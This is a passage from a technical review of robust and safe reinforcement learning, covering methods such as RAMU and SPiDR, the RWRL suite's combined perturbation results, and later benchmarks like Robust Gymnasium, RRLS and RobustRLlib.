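R3C needs a simulator that can repeat the same action under several versions of the physics. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with a method called RAMU. It collects data in one environment and invents the variations afterwards. If a stored step took the system from state s to s′, RAMU creates alternative outcomes

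s̃′ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

where each component of x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2. If a joint moved from 0.50 to 0.60 radians, for example, the alternatives lie between 0.58 and 0.62.

For each stored step, RAMU draws five alternative outcomes and has the critics evaluate them. It then averages the evaluations, giving more weight to bad outcomes (low return for one critic, high cost for the other). Queeney and Benosman chose a weighting formula called the Wang transform, which gives the worst of the five outcomes about 46 percent of the weight and the best about 6 percent. The method falls between an ordinary average, which would give each outcome 20 percent, and a robust MDP, which would give the worst outcome all the weight.

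Queeney and Benosman used five tasks from the RWRL suite: cart-pole swing-up, walker walk, walker run, quadruped walk and quadruped run. An episode could include up to 100 steps that violated the safety constraint. They trained each agent for one million steps with five seeds, then tested it on altered versions of the simulated tasks. All the agents used the same algorithm to handle the constraint. Return and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which trains only for the nominal physics.

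| Training method | Policies within the limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

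Standard safe agents exceeded the safety limit in nearly half the tests. Most of RAMU's improvement came from using invented outcomes. Weighting them equally raised the share of tests within the limit from 51 to 74 percent, and weighting them pessimistically added six points. Domain randomization worked about as well as RAMU when the designer varied the right parameter, but hardly helped otherwise. Adversarial training was slightly safer than RAMU overall because of its results on the quadruped. However, it lets an opponent choose harmful actions on 5 percent of training steps, which would be dangerous on a physical machine.

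RAMU's variations only stretch or shrink the change recorded in the data, so a joint that did not move in the data does not move in any variation. Its theoretical guarantee covers only reweightings of these invented outcomes. Queeney and Benosman claim robustness guarantees, while a later paper on safe transfer to real robots describes RAMU as lacking formal guarantees of safety. Both descriptions are fair, because a guarantee over a chosen set of variations does not cover a machine outside that set.

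### Disagreement between simulators

That later paper is *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the only one of these four algorithm papers with trials on physical robots. *SPiDR* starts from a weakness of domain randomization, which usually requires only that the average cost over all simulated versions stays within the limit. If half the versions produce 40 violations and the other half 160, the average meets a limit of 100, but a real machine that resembles the second half would exceed it.

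SPiDR adds a charge for uncertainty to the cost. At each step, several simulators with different physical parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm computes the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, adds these variances to get v(s, a), and trains on

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + w·v(s, a)

where the weight w sets the degree of pessimism. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, even if none of them predicts a violation. As and colleagues show that on a quadruped robot, disagreement spikes when the robot stumbles or flips over. Any algorithm for CMDPs can then solve the modified problem.

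The justification is a bound on the cost on the real machine:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of (γL / (1 − γ))·D

Here D measures the simulator's prediction error at a given step, and L measures how sharply the future cost can change between nearby states. If the uncertainty penalty is at least as large as the second term and some policy can satisfy the modified constraint, the resulting policy is safe on the real machine. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small prediction error may require a large penalty and make the agent very cautious.

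D and L can't be known without data from the real machine, and disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for D. It works best when the real machine resembles some of the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a loose cable or a slow motor, they can all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty is then zero where it is needed. As and colleagues' proof assumes a bound on the mismatch and a suitable w, and the designer has to supply both.

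The SPiDR paper reports that its method met the constraints on two different robots without any training on them, and that it was substantially safer and better at the tasks than the alternatives. The paper also evaluates SPiDR in simulation on the RWRL suite, the navigation tasks of Safety Gym and a set of race-car tasks. Its introduction names the RWRL suite but not the individual tasks. The robot trials are stronger evidence for the method than another simulated benchmark, because nobody could include the real physics in the training set.

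### Limits under delay

There is much less evidence about constraints under delay. The suite can combine them, but its preset combined challenges omit constraints, and Mankowitz and colleagues varied only physical parameters.

A simple case suggests that delay is dangerous. If a simulation step lasts 10 milliseconds and a cart moves at one metre per second, it travels nine centimetres during a nine-step action delay. A policy that learned without the delay to brake at the last safe moment would cross the position limit by about that much. An agent that trains with the delay can learn to brake earlier, provided it has enough room, but then it can't use part of the track. The yes-or-no signals for the limits don't help, because they change only after the cart has crossed a limit, and the actions already in the queue will push it further.

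### Violations during training

All of these results describe trained policies. The agents broke the limits many times during training, and a Lagrangian method that starts with λ = 0 initially applies no penalty for breaking them. Even an agent that kept to 100 violating steps in every episode would accumulate two million violations over the 20,000 episodes of Calian and colleagues' experiments, and 100,000 over the one million steps of Queeney and Benosman's, although these do no damage on a simulated walker.

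Dulac-Arnold and colleagues stress that constraints matter during learning as well as after it, and the suite can track violations throughout training. They cite methods by Dalal and colleagues (2018) and Pham and colleagues (2017) that add a safety layer to the policy network to correct unsafe actions before the machine executes them. Such methods have allowed agents to learn tasks with no violations during training. Engineers often put a separate watchdog around a controller for the same purpose, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that the agent still needs information about the constraints. Otherwise it may learn to push against the limits and rely on the watchdog to correct it every time.

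SPiDR keeps all training violations in simulation, so the physical robot only runs a finished policy. RAMU could in principle train on a real machine, since it needs only one environment and no adversary. However, its pessimism guards against physics the agent might encounter later and does not prevent the agent from breaking a limit while it is still learning.

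## What happens when the perturbations are combined

Google points out in its announcement of the RWRL suite that few systems have only one difficulty. Machines with slow motors often have noisy sensors and worn joints too. Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, so they can't show whether an agent that copes with a short delay and a little noise separately will cope with both together. The suite's combined challenge applies up to ten perturbations at once.

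### The three presets

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Reward delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Steps for which each action repeats | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Action noise (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Observation noise (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensors (probability, duration) | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |
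| Dropped sensors (probability, duration) | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |
| Dummy inputs | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Range of the changing physical parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took these values from their sweeps of single perturbations. The levels in the last row come from their training experiment with changing physics. The paper does not name the schedule for these changes, so anyone repeating the experiment has to look it up in the code. Easy "repeats" each action for only one step, which is the same as no repetition, so it has nine active perturbations and the other two levels have ten.

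The presets leave out safety constraints and multiple objectives, although the paper's tables attribute the scores to "incorporating all challenges into the system".

### Scores and retention

Both agents trained under the combined challenge, as in the single sweeps. Each table cell below gives the mean return, the standard deviation in brackets, and the retention.

| D4PG | Nominal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
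|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 860 (6) | 482 (85), 56% | 175 (52), 20% | 108 (58), 13% |
| Walker | 983 (10) | 514 (70), 52% | 75 (17), 8% | 60 (18), 6% |
| Quadruped | 999 (0.3) | 788 (87), 79% | 268 (136), 27% | 281 (123), 28% |
| Humanoid | 934 (27) | 103 (22), 11% | 1.3 (1.0), 0.1% | 1.3 (0.8), 0.1% |

| DMPO | Nominal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 859 (18) | 464 (89), 54% | 156 (36), 18% | 138 (56), 16% |
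| Walker | 978 (15) | 474 (75), 49% | 65 (17), 7% | 63 (19), 6% |
| Quadruped | 998 (4) | 568 (211), 57% | 180 (92), 18% | 145 (93), 14% |
| Humanoid | 788 (34) | 1.3 (1.1), 0.2% | 1.3 (0.9), 0.2% | 1.4 (0.8), 0.2% |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that the agents came close to their best performance under each Easy perturbation alone. When all the Easy perturbations were combined, both agents lost about half their return on the cart-pole and the walker, and DMPO's return on the humanoid fell from 788 to about 1.

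The quadruped kept the most performance and the humanoid the least, which matches the order of stability that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed for repeated actions. Observation size doesn't predict the losses, because the quadruped has the most readings of the four bodies but lost the least. Part of the humanoid's loss may also come from its joints, which are much stiffer than standard even at the Easy setting.

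Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude that D4PG is slightly more robust than DMPO on the Easy setting. The humanoid and quadruped scores support this, though DMPO's quadruped results vary widely. D4PG's leads on the cart-pole (18 points) and the walker (40 points) are well within one standard deviation.

### What the floor hides

On the walker, D4PG loses 439 points between Easy and Medium but only 16 between Medium and Hard. Its quadruped score is slightly higher at Hard than at Medium, though the difference is far smaller than the standard deviation. Hard has more than three times the noise of Medium and 50 percent more delay, but the scores barely change because D4PG has already lost most of its return at Medium.

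The paper doesn't report scores for a random or motionless policy, so how much skill remains is hard to judge. A walker earns some reward for keeping its torso upright, so it might reach a return of 60 without being able to walk. The humanoid's return of 1.3 out of 1,000 is close to zero.

A floor can also hide progress. Suppose a new agent could compensate for every sensor fault at Hard. It would still face nine steps of action delay and nine of observation delay, and D4PG performed poorly with nine steps of either one alone. The new agent might therefore score about 60 on the walker, the same as D4PG. Every setting is adjustable, so researchers could add levels between Easy and Medium, where scores are not yet at the floor.

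D4PG struggled with most of the Hard settings even when they were applied one at a time, so a low score on the Hard combination is unsurprising. Only the Easy combination can show whether mild perturbations have a severe effect when combined.

### Delays and sensor faults that add up

Some of the Easy settings are harsher than they look because their effects add up. An action delay and an observation delay of three steps each give a total delay of six steps, which is the Medium value for a single delay. The humanoid's augmented state then has 67 + 6 × 21 = 193 numbers, compared with 130 for either delay alone. At Medium, the total delay is 12 steps and the state has 319 numbers. At Hard, the delay is 18 steps and the state has 445 numbers.

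Reward delay adds to action delay in a similar way. At Easy, an action chosen at step t takes effect at step t + 3, and the reward for step t + 3 arrives at t + 13. At Hard, the first reward that depends on an action arrives 49 steps after the agent chose it, so the learning algorithm has to connect the action to that reward across all the decisions in between.

Stuck and dropped sensors also multiply each other's effect. If all failures are independent, each reading at Easy is sound with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and the probability that all 67 of the humanoid's readings are sound is

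0.99¹³⁴ ≈ 0.26

compared with 0.51 for one type of failure. At Hard, each type puts a sensor out of action for about half the time, so a given reading is sound on only about a quarter of steps. Even then it arrives nine steps late, with noise of standard deviation 1.0.

### Why delay and noise do more than add

Noise makes it harder to compensate for a delay by prediction, as a simple invented system shows:

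xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

Here x is a tilt that grows by 10 percent per step if the agent does nothing, u is the agent's push, and w is action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sensor has an error of 0.1. The agent knows the equation, remembers all its pushes and starts from its newest reading.

With the two delays at Easy, the agent's next push will take effect six steps after that reading, so it must predict the tilt six steps ahead. The variance of its prediction error is

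1.1¹² × 0.1² + (1 + 1.1² + 1.1⁴ + … + 1.1¹⁰) × 0.1²

where the first term comes from the sensor error, which has grown for six steps, and the second from six random errors in the pushes. The table gives the standard deviation of the agent's error in each case.

| What the agent faces | Error in the predicted tilt |
|---|---|
| Delay, no noise | 0 |
| Both kinds of noise, no delay | 0.10 |
| Delay and sensor noise | 0.18 |
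| Delay and action noise | 0.32 |
| Delay and both kinds of noise | 0.36 |

Delay alone causes no error and noise alone causes an error of 0.10, but together they cause 0.36. An agent that also used older readings could reduce the part due to the sensor, but not the 0.32 due to action noise, because that noise affects the tilt after the newest reading.

If the tilt instead shrank by 10 percent per step, as it might for a body that tends to right itself, the error with delay and both kinds of noise would be 0.20. This may partly explain why the quadruped keeps more of its return than the humanoid.

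Changing the dynamics adds another error. Suppose the tilt grows by 15 percent per step but the agent assumes 10. If the tilt starts at 1 and the agent doesn't push, its prediction is off by 0.05 after one step and 0.54 after six. The agent could estimate the growth rate from past motion, but noise and failed sensors make that estimate slower and less accurate.

Remedies for one perturbation can make another more expensive. On the humanoid at Hard, a stack of observations must reach back 11 readings to include the last good value before a ten-step failure. Each observation contains 67 real readings and 50 dummy inputs. The stack also needs the 28 actions that affect the body after its oldest observation, so the total is

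11 × 117 + 28 × 21 = 1,875 inputs

of which 550 are random numbers. An agent without memory has to ignore only 50. The suite's test of dummy inputs alone therefore doesn't show how much they would hinder an agent that stacks observations to deal with failed sensors.

Research on robot control provides some evidence that giving an agent its past actions, the standard remedy for delay, leaves room for improvement when other disturbances are present. *DiAReL* (2023) compared an agent that received its observations and past actions with one that took disturbances into account. With the same number of training samples, the disturbance-aware agent was more stable and robust, both in simulation and on a real robot. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the difficulty came from combining delay with other disturbances.

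### How to test for an interaction

Perturbations interact if their combined effect differs from what their separate effects would predict. A simple way to predict the combined effect is to multiply the fractions of its return that an agent keeps under each perturbation alone. If it keeps 95 percent under one and 90 percent under the other, it should keep about 86 percent under both. Keeping only 60 percent would indicate a harmful interaction, while keeping more than 86 percent would suggest that the perturbations do overlapping damage.

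By this standard, not all of the low scores at Easy are evidence of interaction. The next table shows the share of return that each of the nine perturbations would have to remove to produce the Easy scores without interaction, assuming the share is the same for all nine.

| Body | D4PG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6% | 7% |
| Walker | 7% | 8% |
| Quadruped | 3% | 6% |
| Humanoid | 22% | 51% |

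An agent that loses 6 or 7 percent is arguably still "close to" its best performance, so nine small, independent losses could explain the large combined losses on the cart-pole and walker. To explain the humanoid result the same way, each perturbation alone would have to reduce D4PG's score from 934 to about 731, which is hard to describe as close to its best. The humanoid results are therefore the strongest evidence that the perturbations interact, provided the paper's general statement about single perturbations holds for the humanoid too.

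A proper test would need several sets of runs with identical settings:

- the nominal task, as a reference;
- each of the nine perturbations alone, to measure its separate cost;
- all 36 pairs, to find which perturbations interact;
- the full combination, to see whether the single and pairwise effects explain the whole loss.

That makes 47 conditions. With four bodies, two algorithms and five seeds, each condition takes 40 runs, for a total of 1,880. Testing every combination would take 512 conditions and 20,480 runs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran the single perturbations and the full presets but none of the pairs. The number of runs is a reasonable excuse for not testing every combination, but testing the 36 pairs on the cart-pole with one algorithm would have taken only 180.

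Testing action delay and observation delay together requires no new runs. For agents without memory, three steps of each should have nearly the same effect as a single six-step delay, which the published sweep already includes.

A smaller design removes one perturbation at a time from the full preset, which takes nine conditions. If the score rises sharply without observation noise, for example, a designer knows that better sensors would help in that setting. This test doesn't show which perturbation the noise interacts with. It also fails when scores are near the floor, where removing one of several severe perturbations may change nothing, so it would be much more useful at Easy than at Hard.

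### Unavoidable loss and the agent's own failure

A low score can mean that the task has become impossible or that the agent has learned it badly. Four returns separate these causes:

- V₀, the best possible return on the nominal task;
- V₁, the best possible return on the perturbed task for an agent with memory;
- V₂, the best possible return on the perturbed task for an agent without memory;
- V₃, the return the trained agent actually achieved.

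The total loss is then

V₀ − V₃ = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₃).

No agent can avoid the loss V₀ − V₁. The difference V₁ − V₂ is the loss from having no memory, and V₂ − V₃ is the loss from a failure of learning. The combined results measure only V₃, though the nominal scores are a fair estimate of V₀. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report no upper bound for the perturbed tasks, so when an agent retains 56 percent of its nominal score, we can't tell how much of the other 44 percent a better agent could recover.

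Comparing the two baselines gives a minimum for how much of the loss is a failure of learning. On the humanoid at Easy, D4PG scored 103 and DMPO scored 1.3. Both had the same kind of memoryless network and the same observations, so at least 102 points of DMPO's loss are a failure of learning. On the quadruped, the same comparison gives at least 220 points. The comparison can't identify any failure that both agents share.

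Data from the suite confirm that the baselines lacked information that an agent with memory would have. The online catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists every number in the recorded observations. At Easy, a cart-pole observation contains the five ordinary readings and ten dummy inputs, but none of the six past actions that the augmented state requires. The quadruped's has 78 readings and ten dummies, again without past actions. Since the data store the actions separately, a researcher could add them to the input without collecting anything new. (The catalogue also lists 24 readings for the walker, which supports Tassa and colleagues' figure.)

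Action noise probably causes little of the performance loss at Easy. D4PG explores by adding random noise to its own actions, and the paper gives the standard deviation of this noise as 0.1, the same as the suite's action noise at Easy. The researchers normally scored the policy while it was exploring, so D4PG apparently reached its high nominal scores with this much noise already present. If the two sources are independent, adding the suite's noise raises the total standard deviation only from 0.1 to about 0.14.

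The unavoidable part is likely to be much larger at Hard. Action noise of 1.0 is as large as the strongest push in either direction. If the agent chooses a push of 0.5, the noise reverses its direction about 31 percent of the time, and memory cannot prevent that.

An experimenter could estimate lower and upper bounds on the best achievable score. The score of a recurrent agent with access to its past actions would be a lower bound, because the best policy must do at least as well. For a rough upper bound, the experimenter could train an agent that sees the true current state, the queue of waiting actions and the current value of the changing parameter, with the action delay and action noise still in place. The best policy with this information can't do worse than the best policy without it. But training may not find that policy, so a low score wouldn't prove that the task is impossible.

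### Learning the combined task from logs

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn from fixed records, without controlling the body during training. They trained three DMPO agents with different starting weights, saved each one when it reached roughly 75 percent of its final performance, and used the saved policies to generate the records. They did this once for the nominal tasks and again for the Easy combination.

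They compared an offline version of D4PG, which used the records as its store of experience, with Critic Regularized Regression (CRR). CRR trains a policy to imitate only the recorded actions that its critic rates as better than what the policy would do on average. This keeps the policy near actions for which it has data. Without this restriction, D4PG may choose actions whose value its critic has badly overestimated, and it can't correct the error offline by trying them.

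| Task | Largest dataset | CRR, nominal data | CRR, Easy combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 episodes | Failed | Failed |
| Walker | 5,000 episodes | Decent performance | Failed |
| Quadruped | 500 episodes | Decent performance | Learned something, but sub-optimal |
| Humanoid | 20,000 episodes | Failed | Not tested |

D4PG failed in every case the researchers tried. (One sentence of the paper names a different algorithm, ABM, in place of CRR, but the figure captions and the description of the experiment both say CRR.)

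CRR failed on the cart-pole even with the nominal data, so its failure there with the perturbed data is little evidence about the effect of the combined perturbations. The walker is a better comparison, because CRR did reasonably well without the perturbations and failed with them. On the quadruped, CRR still learned something from 500 episodes of perturbed data.

The two conditions differed in data quality as well as perturbations. DMPO's final score on the walker was 978 on the nominal task and 474 at Easy. Policies at 75 percent of those levels would score about 730 and 360, so CRR had much poorer behaviour to imitate in the Easy data, which may explain some of its loss. An experimenter could separate the two effects by matching the returns in both datasets, for instance by saving the nominal policies earlier in training.

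The humanoid is missing from the Easy experiment because DMPO never learned to make it walk, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered the resulting policy too poor to generate reasonable data. TensorFlow's catalogue nevertheless describes Easy datasets for all four bodies. These belong to RL Unplugged, a 2020 collection of offline benchmarks that includes 40 datasets from the RWRL suite, in five sizes for each body, with and without the Easy combination. If the humanoid data came from a similar policy, an offline learner would have to learn to walk from data with almost no examples of successful walking.

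*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also makes a broader criticism of RL Unplugged, that all of its data come from agents that had trained online. Industrial logs more often come from hand-written rules or existing controllers, which may handle delay and noise competently but rarely take new actions. The survey also found that the RWRL suite was the only offline benchmark at the time to include changing environments, so researchers who wanted to study offline learning under changing physics had little alternative to its data.

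## Training under a perturbation versus testing a frozen policy

The combined-challenge scores measure how well an agent can learn in a perturbed task. An operator who installs a finished controller needs to know whether a policy trained elsewhere will keep working when a motor slows down or a sensor degrades, and an agent can pass either of these tests while failing the other.

### One delay, two results

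The tilt from the previous section gives a simple example. Without noise, it follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ

Suppose an agent without memory pushes against the tilt in proportion to its size, so uₜ = −kxₜ, and learns only the gain k. In the nominal task, each step multiplies the tilt by 1.1 − k. The agent therefore learns k = 1.1, which removes any tilt in one step.

With an action delay of one step, each push responds to the previous tilt:

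xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − kxₜ₋₁

The tilt now dies away only if the gain k is between 0.1 and 1. The frozen policy's gain of 1.1 is just above that range, so it overcorrects, and its swings grow by about 5 percent per step. An agent that trains with the delay can learn a lower gain, such as 0.3. The table shows the tilt under both policies, starting from 1 with no push in the first step.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
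|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, k = 1.1 | 1 | 0.11 | −1.32 | 1.17 | 0.43 | −1.85 |
| Trained with the delay, k = 0.3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

This agent copes well with the delay when trained with it but fails when the delay is added after training, so an experimenter's conclusion will be correct only for the test they ran. The gentler gain also corrects the tilt more slowly in the nominal task, removing only 20 percent of it per step.

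A reward delay has the opposite effect. It can make learning harder, but it can't change the actions of a frozen policy.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the two procedures in-training and post-training evaluation and compare them on the half-cheetah. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of agents that use PPO, a standard algorithm. Their plots show that performance falls quickly as the noise increases, especially when the agent has trained without it.

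### Robust Gymnasium and RRLS

Robust Gymnasium contains more than 60 tasks, from simple walking bodies to robot hands. Users can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or physics, either throughout training or only during testing. Apart from the half-cheetah comparison, most of the main experiments disturb training as well, so they mainly measure how well algorithms learn under disturbance. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse when the ant's gravity and wind varied or when the hopper's body changed shape. One safe-learning algorithm, PCRPO, did better with noise than without. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve performance.

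Another experiment used a large language model as an adversary. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to observe. These false states reduced PPO's performance on the Ant task more than uniform random noise did.

*RRLS*, which Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues released in 2024, focuses on testing frozen policies. For each task, it defines ranges for up to three physical parameters, such as friction and the masses of two body parts. After training, the policy runs on a regular grid of values from these ranges, and the experimenter reports the policy's worst and average results.

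A frozen policy may have trained on the same range of physics it is tested on. Of the five algorithms that Zouitine and colleagues compared, TD3 trained only on the standard body. Domain randomization drew its training physics from the same ranges as the test, and M2TD3 trained with an adversary that searched those ranges for the worst physics. RARL trained instead with an adversary that pushes on the body, and NR-MDP with one that mixes its own actions into the agent's.

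The comparison used five tasks, ten seeds and five million training steps. Each column of the table is scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Algorithm | What varied in training | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | Physics, at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Physics, chosen by an adversary | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | Forces on the body | 0.33 | −0.30 |
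| NR-MDP | Actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization did best on average and M2TD3 did best in the worst case, as their objectives would suggest. NR-MDP did worse than TD3 by both measures, so training against interference with the actions did not prepare the policy for a heavier torso. Results varied a lot around these averages. On the task in which a humanoid stands up, the spread for TD3, M2TD3 and domain randomization was two to four times the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. The paper also wrongly reports that RARL beat domain randomization in the worst case on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. In its table, RARL is ahead only on the other two tasks, the ant and the humanoid.

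The test ranges are wide and often lopsided. The ant's torso has a standard mass of 0.33 but is tested from 0.1 to 3.0, so most of the grid consists of much heavier ants. TD3's scores therefore measure performance after large changes in one direction, which is a harsh test for a policy that has only controlled one body.

### Twenty-three algorithms under one protocol

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the frozen test to a much larger group of algorithms. The library contains six standard algorithms and 17 robust ones. Eight of the robust algorithms learn offline from fixed data, seven learn by controlling the simulated body, and two are the safe-learning methods SPiDR and RAMU. Variants count separately, including two versions of RARL built on different standard algorithms.

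The perturbations fall into six categories by source: physics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, latency (late or irregular timing), and semantics. A semantic shift changes the look or layout of a scene, such as by moving the goal or blurring the camera image. The 273 configurations, each a perturbation with a particular setting, belong to three groups.

| Test | Configurations | Algorithms | What changes |
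|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 220 | 20 | One factor at a time, at four levels of severity |
| Separate sources | 44 | 16 | Different kinds of perturbation, mainly on the hopper |
| Mixtures | 9 | 2 | Several sources at once, and each source alone, on the hopper and a pushing arm |

The standard procedure is to train each algorithm with five seeds, freeze each final policy, and run it for 20 episodes under each condition, which gives 100 episodes per algorithm and condition. For reward perturbations, Chen, Hu and colleagues instead apply the perturbation during training and then test the policy on the nominal task.

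Scores use the formula

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the mean result, and R_min and R_max are fixed reference values for the task. On the hopper these are −20.27, the return of a random policy, and 3,234.3, the return of an expert. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

This measure differs from retention, which compares an agent's score under the perturbation with its own nominal score. If one agent falls from 90 to 60 and another from 50 to 45, the second retains 90 percent of its score and the first only 67 percent, but the first still performs better under the perturbation.

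### A lead that shrinks

On the main grid, the robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at all four severity levels. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, while both groups' scores fell.

The smaller lead means that an operator gains fewer points from robust training in the conditions where help is most needed, though robust training may keep its relative advantage. If the robust algorithms' average score fell from 60 to 30 and the other algorithms' fell from 50 to 25, the lead would shrink from 10 points to 5, but the robust algorithms would still score 20 percent higher.

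The result also covers only some of the six sources. The main grid changes gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, engine power and wind, and includes a few adversarial changes to actions in the maze tasks. It has no delays or sensor noise. For the three walking and hopping bodies, the mildest level multiplies the changed quantity by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4.

Part of the robust algorithms' lead comes from the standard algorithms they build on. Chen, Hu and colleagues account for this by also comparing robust algorithms with the standard ones they build on, where a matching one exists. One family of offline methods, which learn a model that generates possible futures, beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the algorithm they all build on, by only 2.5 (95 percent interval −0.3 to 4.9). The two families that learn by controlling the body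 gained more over the algorithms they build on, 5.5 and 6.6 points.

Longer training explains some of the remaining gain. The ATLA and ATLA-SA algorithms trained for about five million steps, while the PPO agents they build on trained for two million. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept this difference to match the original ATLA experiments. The comparison doesn't show how well PPO would have done with three million more steps.

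### Late actions and mixtures

Chen, Hu and colleagues used only the strongest algorithm of each kind for the mixtures, ATLA-SA among those that control the body and RORL among those that learn from fixed data. The hopper's mixture changes friction, mass and motor strength, pushes the torso, adds noise to the actions, and delays them by one or two steps. These settings come from OmniH2O, a system for controlling humanoid robots. The arm's mixture follows earlier work on transferring policies from simulation to a physical arm, and also moves the goal by 25 centimetres.

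Changed physics lowered scores the most on both bodies. Latency alone also lowered the hopper's score by about two-thirds. Each step in this task lasts 8 milliseconds, so the delay was at most 16 milliseconds. Chen, Hu and colleagues explain that a late action makes a balancing body fall, whereas another machine might only move more slowly. On the arm, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter.

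In the RWRL results, by contrast, D4PG and DMPO stayed close to their best performance with a delay of three steps. Unlike the hopper's policies, they had trained with that delay. The bodies and algorithms also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to training. But it is consistent with the tilt example, in which a single step of delay makes a good policy useless.

When all the changes in a mixture acted together, both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores and did worse than under any single change. For the hopper, latency alone had already reduced scores to about a third of nominal. The robotics researchers who chose these settings varied the physics during training to prepare a policy for a real robot, but here the policies encounter the full mixture only after training. A low score therefore shows that robustness to one change doesn't automatically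 extend to the others, but it doesn't show that the mixture is too hard to learn.

### Why the stated target is a poor guide

Each robust algorithm is designed for a particular perturbation. ATLA-SA targets errors in observations, and DR-SAC, which combines domain randomization with SAC, targets changed physics. In the hopper tests that perturbed one source at a time, DR-SAC was best under changed physics and also under late execution, while ATLA-SA was best under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions. Among the offline algorithms, the best one varied with the source perturbed.

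One reason is that different faults can damage a policy in the same way. ATLA-SA penalises a policy when its actions differ a lot between similar observations. In the tilt example, this would lower the gain k from 1.1, because a smaller gain turns an error in the observed tilt into a smaller error in the push. If k fell below 1, the policy would also survive the one-step delay, even though the penalty wasn't designed for delays.

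An algorithm's results can also depend on parts other than the idea it is named for. ATLA-SA has a recurrent network with a history of 100 steps, so it can infer a lasting disturbance from past observations. That memory could help against several sources of perturbation, and the published comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the adversary or the penalty. DR-SAC builds on SAC, which reuses old experience. Algorithms of this type generally scored higher on the walking and hopping tasks, whether or not they were robust.

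The training ranges also matter. On these bodies, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, so the main grid's mildest tests of these quantities are at the edge of its training range and the others are outside it. Another algorithm with the same target but no training on varied motor strength would start at a disadvantage. Chen, Hu and colleagues warn that the rankings depend on the task and on the exact perturbation that represents each source. An engineer who expects noisy sensors should therefore test several algorithms with that noise, including ones not designed for it.

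### An open drawer and a strained arm

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested five PPO-based algorithms on two simulated robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that opens a drawer, using three seeds and 128 episodes per condition. The most important drawer comparison is between DR-PPO, which is PPO with domain randomization, and a version of SPiDR, both trained with varied physics. Each of the 14 test conditions moved one property, such as the drawer's damping or the delay of the arm's actions, beyond its training range.

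An episode counts as a success if the drawer opens by more than 30 centimetres, and as safe if the total cost for straining the joints against their limits stays below 20.

| Algorithm | Drawer opened | Episodes within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO | About 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

The two policies would look equal if only their success rates were reported. DR-PPO's 0 percent is less surprising because, unlike SPiDR, it doesn't train with the joint-limit budget as a constraint. DR-PPO might exceed the budget on the standard drawer too, in which case the cause would be its objective and not the changed physics. SPiDR did well, but it still exceeded the budget in about one episode in six.

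On the humanoid, the algorithms with the highest returns were also not the safest. When the robot's actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two with the highest returns kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, and SPiDR in particular, did well on both return and safety for both robots.

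### One perturbation at a time in LIBERO-MOR

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and produce a series of movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It used already trained policies and added perturbations only during the test.

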